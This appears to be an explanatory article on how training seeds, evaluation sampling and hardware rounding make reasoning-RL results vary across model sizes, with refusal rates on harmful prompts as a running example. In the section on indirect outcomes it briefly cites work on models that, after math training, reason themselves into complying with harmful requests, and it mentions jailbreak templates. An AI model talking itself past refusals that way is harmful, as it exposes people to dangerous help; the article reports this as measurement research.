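# Seed-to-seed variance in reasoning reinforcement learning across model sizes

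## What a size ladder of reasoning-trained models measures, and what a seed is

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) trains a language model on problems with checkable answers, usually in mathematics or code. The model writes out its reasoning, an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers often apply the same training recipe to models of several sizes to see how the outcome changes with size. The resulting models form a size ladder, and each size is a rung. A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training. Training again with a different seed gives a somewhat different model, and the larger that difference is, the less a ladder can show about the effect of size.

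In a hypothetical experiment, a team takes six pretrained models from one family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trains each once with the same reasoning RL. It then sends every trained model the same few hundred harmful requests and counts the refusals.

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 70% | 71% | 74% | 73% | 76% | 78% |

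Refusals rise by 8 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, with a small dip at 7B. Each figure comes from one run, meaning one complete training of one base model with one training seed, so the rise doesn't establish that larger models come out of reasoning training safer. If the team trained all six models again with new seeds, the refusal rates might rise more steeply with size, stay flat, or fall. The scatter of the six figures around a straight line gives only a weak hint as to which.

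Real ladders look much like this one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the open Qwen2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B and listed one trained model per size. Average accuracy on its mathematics tests runs from 20.9% at 0.5B to 61.9% at 32B, a gap too large for almost any plausible seed noise to explain. Seed noise could more easily explain an 8-point gap in refusals. The ladder also shows how hard it is to keep a recipe constant. The 0.5B model trained on easier problems than the rest, the two smallest models had a simpler prompt, and the 32B model had a tenfold stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point. Each of these changes could produce a difference between models that looks like an effect of size.

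### How the training works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for reasoning RL. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied it to a far larger model. One training step works as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of questions. DeepSeek-AI used 32 per step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.
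2. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Group sizes vary: 8 in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.
3. A rule gives each answer a reward, in the simplest version 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, because a program can check it without anyone's judgment.
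4. The program turns each reward into an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse an answer did than the others in its group.
5. It adjusts the model so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

With $G$ answers to a question and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

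where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. Older methods trained a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer ought to be; GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. Two brakes limit the adjustment. A clipping rule removes the benefit of moving a token's probability more than a set fraction (20% in *SimpleRL-Zoo*) from the value it had when the model wrote the answer, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

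Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433 if we divide by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the convention matters a little. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.62 and −0.54.

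Suppose this model solves the question a quarter of the time on average. The most likely result is then two right answers out of eight, but this happens in only 31% of groups. With three right, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. With one right, the correct answer gets 2.65. This is an example of the extra weight that GRPO puts on questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In 10% of groups no answer is right, so all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes no signal to the update, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. The same model, given the same question and recipe, therefore gets a different update depending on which answers it happened to sample.

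### Why refusals are an indirect outcome

The checker compares answers to mathematics problems with an answer key. The procedure includes no harmful requests, and refusals neither earn nor lose reward. To train DeepSeek-R1 for harmlessness, DeepSeek-AI built a separate reward model, using 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It added this reward at a later stage, during the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. A ladder of models trained only with the mathematics reward has no such safety reward.

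Refusals can still change, because the same parameters produce both solutions to equations and replies to requests for weapon recipes. Researchers disagree about whether refusals weaken. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves reasoning without degrading safety, while *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless training in mathematics or code, comply with harmful requests because of their own written reasoning.

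Other abilities outside the reward behave irregularly too. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that mathematics training barely changed scores in code and science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Zeng and colleagues, who also trained only on mathematics, saw Qwen2.5-14B rise from 24.8% to 50.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Llama-3.1-8B slipped from 22.7% to 20.2%. Thousands of updates push every run toward higher mathematics accuracy, but there is no comparable pressure on refusals. Two runs could therefore plausibly finish with the same mathematics score and quite different refusal rates, though the size of the difference would have to be measured.

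A safety score is the rate of some safety-relevant behavior on a fixed set of prompts, which papers define differently. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports refusals on 420 harmful prompts from three public collections, as judged by another language model. *Self-Jailbreaking* has a judge model rate answers to 313 prompts from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe) and reports the share that are harmful, so a higher score means a less safe model. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning*, matching answers against a list of stock refusal phrases undercounts refusals by an amount that depends on a model's style. With that method, a change in phrasing from one model size to the next could look like a change in behavior.

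### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

The training seed fixes the random choices of one run. In reasoning RL these are chiefly:

- the order of the questions and their division into batches;
- the tokens the model samples in every answer, and through them which answers earn reward;
- the starting values of any new parameters, where a recipe adds a small set of them and trains those instead of the whole model.

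It leaves the base model, the collection of questions, the reward rule and settings such as the learning rate as they were.

The spread between seeds can be compared across studies only if the seeds changed the same things. Tan and colleagues sorted their problems from easy to hard, which removes most of the randomness from the problem order but not from the sampled answers. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where the models imitate worked solutions without reinforcement learning, each seed changes both the subsample of training data and the starting values.

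Small differences between training runs have many chances to grow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, and the updated model then generated the next round. Two runs that diverge in the first round therefore also train on different text in the second.

Two runs with the same seed may still differ. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which some processors generate answers continuously while others update the model and send over new parameters as soon as they are ready. The version of the model that generates a given stretch of text therefore depends on the timing of the machines, which the seed does not control.

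The evaluation seed fixes the tokens that the finished model samples when it answers the test prompts. Its effect depends on the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Tan and colleagues tested at 0.7 and Zeng and colleagues at 1.0. Always taking the most probable token removes the sampling. Repeating a test with ten evaluation seeds gives a better estimate of one model's score, but no information about what another training run would have produced.

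### Standard deviation and standard error

If the team in the invented ladder example trained the 7B model four more times, each with a new training seed, it might get refusal rates of 70, 74, 71 and 77%. Together with the 73% in the original table, these have a mean of 73%. The five deviations from the mean are −3, 1, −2, 4 and 0, and their squares sum to 30. Dividing by four gives 7.5. The divisor is one less than the number of runs, which is the usual correction when a few runs stand in for all those the team might have made. The square root of 7.5, about 2.7 percentage points, is the standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically lands from the mean.

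The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the whole study. For the mean of five independent runs, it is 2.7 / √5 ≈ 1.2 points. If the team trained 20 runs instead, the standard error would halve to about 0.6, but the standard deviation would stay near 2.7 because individual runs would vary as much as before. Papers print either figure after a ± sign, so readers have to check which one is meant. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 7.9 points.

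These numbers make the original ladder's results look less reliable. If the team had done only the 7B run that scored 77, the 7B model would have beaten the 14B model, and if they had done only the one that scored 70, it would have tied with the smallest model. If the spread is the same at every size, the difference between single runs at two sizes has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.7 ≈ 3.9 points, about half the 8-point gap between the smallest and largest models.

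A measured score differs from what is typical of its size for three reasons. The first is evaluation noise, the variation in the measured score of a single finished model. The second is the training run's own deviation, because another seed would have led to a model with a different true score. The size of this deviation across runs is the training-run variance. The third is the base-model effect. A particular pretrained 7B model may refuse more or less than 7B models generally do, and every run that starts from it inherits that difference. The spread of the five scores mixes the first two but cannot include the third, since all five runs began from the same base model.

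### Why most ladders have one run per rung

More runs are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. DeepSeek-AI reported that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours for one run of an 8B model and up to 16,000 for each run that compared recipes. Their whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Repeating one 16,000-hour run with five different seeds would have taken 80,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of that total.

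Repeating a run also takes much more computation for larger models. Tan and colleagues estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token. If all six models in the invented ladder process the same number of tokens, the 32B run uses 64 times as much computation as the 0.5B run. Repeating the 32B run would add 55% to the ladder's total, compared with less than 1% for the 0.5B run. Some groups still repeat runs, including Tan and colleagues, who ran each configuration three times on a Qwen2.5 ladder that reaches 72B.

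## Noise from testing one trained model

Testing a finished model again takes far less compute than training it again, so a team can measure evaluation noise even when it can train only one model per size. If the team in the invented ladder sent its 7B model the same harmful requests a second time, the refusal rate might move from 73% to 71% or 75%, even though the model had not changed.

### Sampled answers and chosen prompts

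For each prompt $i$, the model has some probability $p_i$ of showing the behavior that the test counts, such as a refusal or a correct answer. If it answers each of $n$ prompts $K$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}}_{\text{prompt choice}}$$

The sampling term treats each answer as the toss of a biased coin. Its variance, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is largest when the probability is one half and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. The prompt-choice term reflects that the model's average could have been somewhat higher or lower on a different set of equally good prompts. $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the probabilities across the large pool of prompts that the test stands for. Miller (2024) sets out this split in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and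 works through a case in which the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one answer per question, the sampling term is then twice the prompt-choice term. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because only more prompts reduce the prompt-choice term.

The prompt-choice term matters if a team wants to know how often its model refuses harmful requests in general, but not if it only wants to know how often the model refuses these particular requests. Rerunning the test won't reveal the size of this error, because every rerun uses the same prompts.

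The sampling term can be estimated by computing the variance of the answers to each question, averaging over questions and dividing by $n$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this is much more precise than running the whole test several times and taking the variance of the total scores, which wastes most of the information. In a simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the variance of the estimate from total scores was about 500 times as large. The per-question method works because the model samples its answer to each question independently of the others. It fails for training seeds, since one training run shifts the answers to many questions together.

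### Thirty mathematics questions and 440 safety prompts

The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test, has 30 questions. Suppose a model answers each once and averages 29%. If every question had the same 29% chance of a right answer, the sampling term would give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.71 / 30} \approx 0.083$$

or 8.3 percentage points. This is the most it can be at that average. Questions usually differ in difficulty, and then the sampling error is smaller. Suppose the model always solves six of the questions, never solves 18, and solves the remaining six 45% of the time. Its average is still 29%, but only six questions can change from one test to the next, and the sampling error falls to 4.1 points. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution, with many questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right, fits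 real results well. Under that distribution the sampling term is exactly half the total variance, which here means about 5.9 points. Sixteen answers per question would bring this down to 1.5 points.

For the second case, suppose a model complies with 20% of 440 harmful prompts and answers each prompt once. With a single answer per prompt, the two terms always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average rate, however the probabilities vary from prompt to prompt. The total standard error is

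$$\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80 / 440} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 24%. How much of this a team can remove by collecting more answers depends on how many refusal decisions flip between samples. If the model did the same thing every time on every prompt, extra answers would remove nothing. With the U-shaped distribution, ten answers per prompt would reduce the error to 1.4 points. All of Wang's measurements come from tests of correctness, so his distribution may not fit refusals.

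Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Safety collections often contain several versions of one request, such as the same question in different jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get around a refusal). If the 440 prompts were 44 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treated all ten alike, the test would be only as informative as 44 prompts, and the standard error would be 6.0 points. Miller measured this effect on ordinary tests using Anthropic models. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions were assumed to be independent.

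The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable on small tests because it assumes the score follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, shows by simulation that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should when a test has few questions. The problem is worse for safety scores, which are often close to 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 30 harmful prompts in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model that complies 9.5% of the time would refuse 30 independent prompts in a row about once in 20 tests.

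### The same prompts at every size

A size ladder needs the differences between models more than their absolute scores. If every model gets the same prompts, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and the part of the error that they share drops out of the differences. For two models A and B, the prompt-choice term of the difference is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_A) + \text{Var}(p_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{n}$$

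The covariance is large when the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. Each model samples its own answers, so the sampling errors don't cancel.

The table below extends the 440-prompt case to a comparison of two model sizes. Both models comply 20% of the time, the two terms are equal for each model, and the models' compliance probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. The entries are standard errors of the difference in compliance rate, in percentage points.

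| | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts at each size | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Same prompts at each size | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Testing both models on the same prompts and sampling more answers per prompt each reduce the error only modestly on their own, but together they cut it by more than half. Wang's measurements show the same pattern. He had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the prompt-choice error in the difference between two models was typically less than half the sampling error. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on software repair tasks, it was about a sixth of the sampling error.

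The cancellation is weaker when different prompts are hard for models of different sizes. For example, some of the harmful requests might be in a simple cipher that the 32B model can read and the 0.5B model cannot. The 32B model would sometimes comply, while the 0.5B model would produce nonsense, which the judge would count as harmless. A test with many cipher prompts would then show safety falling with size, while a test with few might show it rising. Giving every model the same prompts does not remove this error from the trend, and neither does sampling more answers per prompt. Wang compared only pairs of models with fairly similar scores. The prompts that are hard for the smallest model in a ladder may overlap much less with those that are hard for the largest.

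Shared prompts also do nothing for a comparison between two ladders that different teams tested on different prompt sets.

### Whether greedy decoding removes the noise

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, in principle removes sampling noise by making each $p_i$ either 0 or 1. Miller advises against it unless the team wants to study greedy behavior. In his example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which raises $\text{Var}(p)$ from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is the same under both methods, but collecting more answers per question can reduce it by up to two thirds with sampling and not at all with greedy decoding.

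Greedy decoding may also change what the score measures. A model that refuses each of 100 borderline requests 55% of the time scores about 55% under sampling and 100% under greedy decoding. If another training seed produced a model that refuses each request 45% of the time, the sampled score would fall by about 10 points and the greedy score by 100. Real prompts are never this uniform, but greedy decoding can still magnify a small difference between training runs.

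Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, trained two 1.5B models with GRPO on various selections of mathematics problems, using four training seeds for each selection. They tested the same finished models with both sampling and greedy decoding. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output. Under sampling, the standard deviation across seeds of its average over six tests was 0.4 to 1.0 points in nine of the ten training setups and 1.7 in the other. Under greedy decoding, it was 2.7 to 9.6 points in nine setups and 2.0 in the other. The spread was larger under greedy decoding in all ten setups, and the averages were 10 to 18 points lower.

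Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. A reasoning model sometimes writes the same passage twice, which makes a third copy more likely, and a greedy decoder never picks the less likely token that would break the loop. The model then uses up its token limit without giving an answer. Before any reinforcement learning, 22.5% of this model's greedy answers to the training problems ended in a word-for-word loop. A small difference in one token's probability can determine whether a problem triggers a loop, so models from two similar training runs may fail on quite different problems.

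Loops probably don't explain all of the growth in spread. The greedy test used one answer per problem and a limit of 12,288 tokens, while the sampled test used four answers and a limit of 32,768. Going from four answers to one can at most double the sampling error, and the spread more than doubled in nearly every setup. Nobody, however, measured the effect of the tighter limit separately. The other model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fell into loops almost as often before training (21.3%), but its token limit was the same in both tests and its spread barely changed. A team that tests reasoning models of several sizes with greedy decoding and a tight token limit may therefore be partly measuring how often each size runs out of tokens.

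At less extreme temperatures, changing the temperature may only move noise from one term to the other. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8.

### How rounding changes a long answer

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. One example is adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format in which most language models run. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

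A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many prompts it handles together). The resulting differences in token probabilities are tiny and usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the greedy decoder picked "have". Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers differ from that point on. An answer of several thousand tokens contains many such near-ties.

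Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7B or 8B parameters under 12 configurations, which covered every combination of two Nvidia GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All runs used greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
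|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Scores varied more for the two R1-Distill models, which write long reasoning, than for the other two models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision. The length of its AIME answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Sampling one answer to each of 30 questions gives a standard error of at most 9.1 points. The 9.15-point spread in its AIME scores is about that large, so for this model and test, greedy decoding in BF16 was no steadier than drawing one random answer per question.

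When the same group sampled the answers, the spread for this model on AIME fell to 1.7 points with 16 answers per question and 0.37 with 64. They attribute the remaining spread largely to rounding, but ordinary sampling could account for it. Independent draws would produce a spread of up to 2.3 points with 16 answers and up to 1.1 with 64. Spreads of 1.2 and 0.7 points remained even at 32-bit precision, which reduces rounding error. A rounding difference probably acts like a new evaluation seed, because once one token changes, the rest of the answer is effectively a fresh draw. If so, rounding prevents a team from reproducing its sampled scores exactly but adds little to the noise that the formula already counts.

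Engineers can make the arithmetic repeatable, but doing so takes more memory or time. Full 32-bit precision doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Another approach keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this slows the main matrix calculations by about 20% and still gives different results on different types of processor. The difference between processors affects a ladder of model sizes if the larger models need different hardware from the smaller ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) also found that decoding settings and hardware can change how reasoning models rank.

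Fixing the random seed makes scores repeatable, which helps with finding bugs but does not make the scores more accurate. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a fixed random seed for all its evaluations. Repeating the test on the same system may give the same score, but that score is still only one sample from the range that different seeds would give.

### Repeated tests and multi-turn conversations

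In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test 30 times, covering 12 models and ten reasoning strategies (procedures such as searching over several partial solutions) on six tasks. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so running each strategy once would have missed the better one about a quarter of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. The experiment doesn't show why, because the models ran on commercial services whose batching and hardware the researchers could not control, and some of the strategies make random choices. Asking three of the models to reason for longer raised the cost without reducing the spread.

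They also split the variance of individual scores by possible source. Across models, only 0.6% came from shifts that affected a whole run at once, while 26.7% remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, model, question and other factors. Independent sampling on each question would produce this pattern, in which single answers vary a lot but the average over many of them varies little.

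The most relevant result for comparing model sizes is in the abstract of another version of *ReasonBENCH*, which reports that larger models within a family had higher and more stable scores. This may be partly because the variance $p(1-p)$ shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% toward 100%. The same would apply to refusal rates that approach 100%. A team should therefore estimate evaluation noise separately at each size, since a figure from the 7B model may be too small for the 0.5B model.

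Small differences have more time to grow in conversations with several turns. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested five models with ten seeds each on a benchmark that requires calling software tools. Scores on single-turn tasks were fairly stable, but scores on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3 points. A different call early on changes what the tool returns, which affects the rest of the conversation. Safety tests that try to wear down a model's refusals over several turns could vary in the same way. The variance formula still applies to these tests if the team scores each conversation as a whole, counts it as one prompt, and repeats it from the start.

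The test setup affected scores more than the seed did. Liu and colleagues found that putting the earlier conversation into a single message, instead of using the model's own multi-turn format, lowered multi-turn scores by 6 to 8 points. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation lowered reasoning models' scores by another 2 to 5 points. Repeating the test under one setup does not average out these effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same point about temperature and scoring method, whose influence shrinks only when a team tries several settings. In a ladder, a fixed setup can distort the trend if model sizes respond to it differently. Small models often follow formatting instructions less reliably than large ones, so a team can check a trend by repeating the test at every size with a second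 prompt format.

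## Re-evaluations of published reinforcement learning gains

Many papers on reasoning RL report gains of a few points on AIME 2024, which is about as much as one model's score can vary by chance between tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested released models under a common setup, and several published gains disappeared. It tested one released model per method and retrained none, so its results describe evaluation noise and cannot show how much results vary between training runs with different seeds.

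### Nine models and 20 evaluation seeds

The group first measured how much scores vary when only the evaluation seed changes. It tested six models with 1.5B parameters and three with 7B. One of the 1.5B models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill-1.5B below), and the other five were versions of it that various teams had trained further with RL. The group ran each model 20 times on each of AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 (40 questions from another American mathematics competition).

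The paper's text gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation on AIME 2024, because it exceeds the 9.1-point maximum for 30 sampled answers. The largest AIME 2024 value in the paper's results table is 8.9. The caption of the figure showing the 20 tests refers only to variation of up to 15% on AIME 2024 and 13% on AMC 2023. These figures are more likely to be the gaps between a model's best and worst tests. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, 20 of them typically span about 15 points. The table is therefore a better guide for a team planning its own tests. It gives AIME 2024 standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points for the 1.5B reasoning models.

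The group then varied the test settings, including top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

| What changed | Largest reported difference in score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five in all | 8 points for a 1.5B model, 6 for a 7B model |
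| Evaluation software, two packages | 4.5 points for one model, none for the other |

Some of these differences probably include sampling noise. The cluster comparison averaged scores over several seeds. If it used ten seeds, the study's default for AIME 2024, and scores from single tests had a standard deviation of 6 points, the five averages would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines. The software comparison used only three seeds, and its 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors.

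The group found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, and it recommends tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model. Tuning on the test questions would inflate the reported scores. Suppose 11 temperatures are equally good, and each is scored by averaging ten seeds whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring temperature will then score about 2.5 points too high on average. In a comparison across model sizes, this bias would be larger at sizes where scores are noisier, so it is better to choose the temperature on separate prompts.

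The main recommendation is to test with at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and report the mean and standard deviation. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of ten seeds has a standard error of 1.6 points. On a fixed set of questions, that is precise enough to detect a gain of 8 points but not a gain of 2.

### Which gains survived

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same type of rented machine with the same software. They used ten seeds on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the larger tests. The table below shows R1-Distill-1.5B and seven RL-trained versions of it. It leaves out two others trained mainly to give shorter answers, neither of which beat R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, and the gains in standard errors are calculated from them.

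| Model | AIME 2024 score (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors | AIME 2025 gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
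| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

For DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, the standard error of the difference between the two ten-seed averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.6^2 + 4.8^2}{10}} \approx 2.6$$

and the gain of 8.3 points is about 3.2 times as large. For Open-RS2, the standard error is 2.9 and the gain of 2.6 points is only 0.9 times as large, so chance could easily produce it.

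The paper's opening figure makes a stricter comparison, between the improved models' scores and the range of single-test scores of R1-Distill-1.5B. The paper concludes that the improvements fall entirely within that range. However, DeepScaleR's average is 1.7 standard deviations above the starting model's. A single test could score that high by luck, but an average over ten tests very rarely would.

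The group concludes that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. STILL-3 is a harder case because its gain of 2.6 standard errors on AIME 2024 would pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison. If there were no real difference, a gap this large in either direction would have a probability of about 2% in a single comparison, but the probability of at least one such gap across nine RL-trained models is as much as 16%. All nine gains also depend on the same measurement of the starting model, 28.7%. If that score is 2 points too low, every gain in the AIME 2024 column is 2 points too high.

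The group says FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025 and takes this as a sign of overfitting. The table only weakly supports that reading, because the gain was 2.9 points smaller on the newer test and the standard error of that difference is also about 2.9 points.

These calculations treat the 30 questions as fixed, so they leave out the error from the choice of questions. If DeepScaleR's true gain varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, including that error would raise the standard error from 2.6 to 4.5 points, and the gain would be only 1.9 standard errors. AIME 2025 provides a check on a different set of 30 questions, and DeepScaleR gained almost as much there.

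RL had a much clearer effect on models that had not already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH500 before RL and between 76.5% and 79.4% after three different recipes, with standard deviations of at most 1.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.6% to 83.9% with the Open Reasoner Zero recipe. The distilled models had probably already learned much of what a short RL run can add.

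Even these gains did not all extend to newer questions. Two of the three recipes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its AIME 2024 score by 7.3 and 10.0 points but changed its AIME 2025 score by only 0.1 and −0.9 points. For each recipe, the difference between the two years is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group again suggests overfitting. AIME 2025 was also harder for this model, which scored 8.7% on it before RL compared with 20.7% on AIME 2024, and small improvements may be harder to detect on a harder exam.

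### A second retest with longer-trained models

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested about 40 models, sampling 32 answers to each question. The two groups agree on most of the models they both tested. All figures below are AIME 2024 scores in percent.

| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
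|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | – | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.1 | – | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v2 | – | – | 51.8 |

Open-RS3 again showed no gain, and DeepScaleR gained 7.4 points, close to its earlier 8.3. STILL-3's gain fell from 6.0 points to 0.3, which suggests that its gain in the first retest was partly due to chance.

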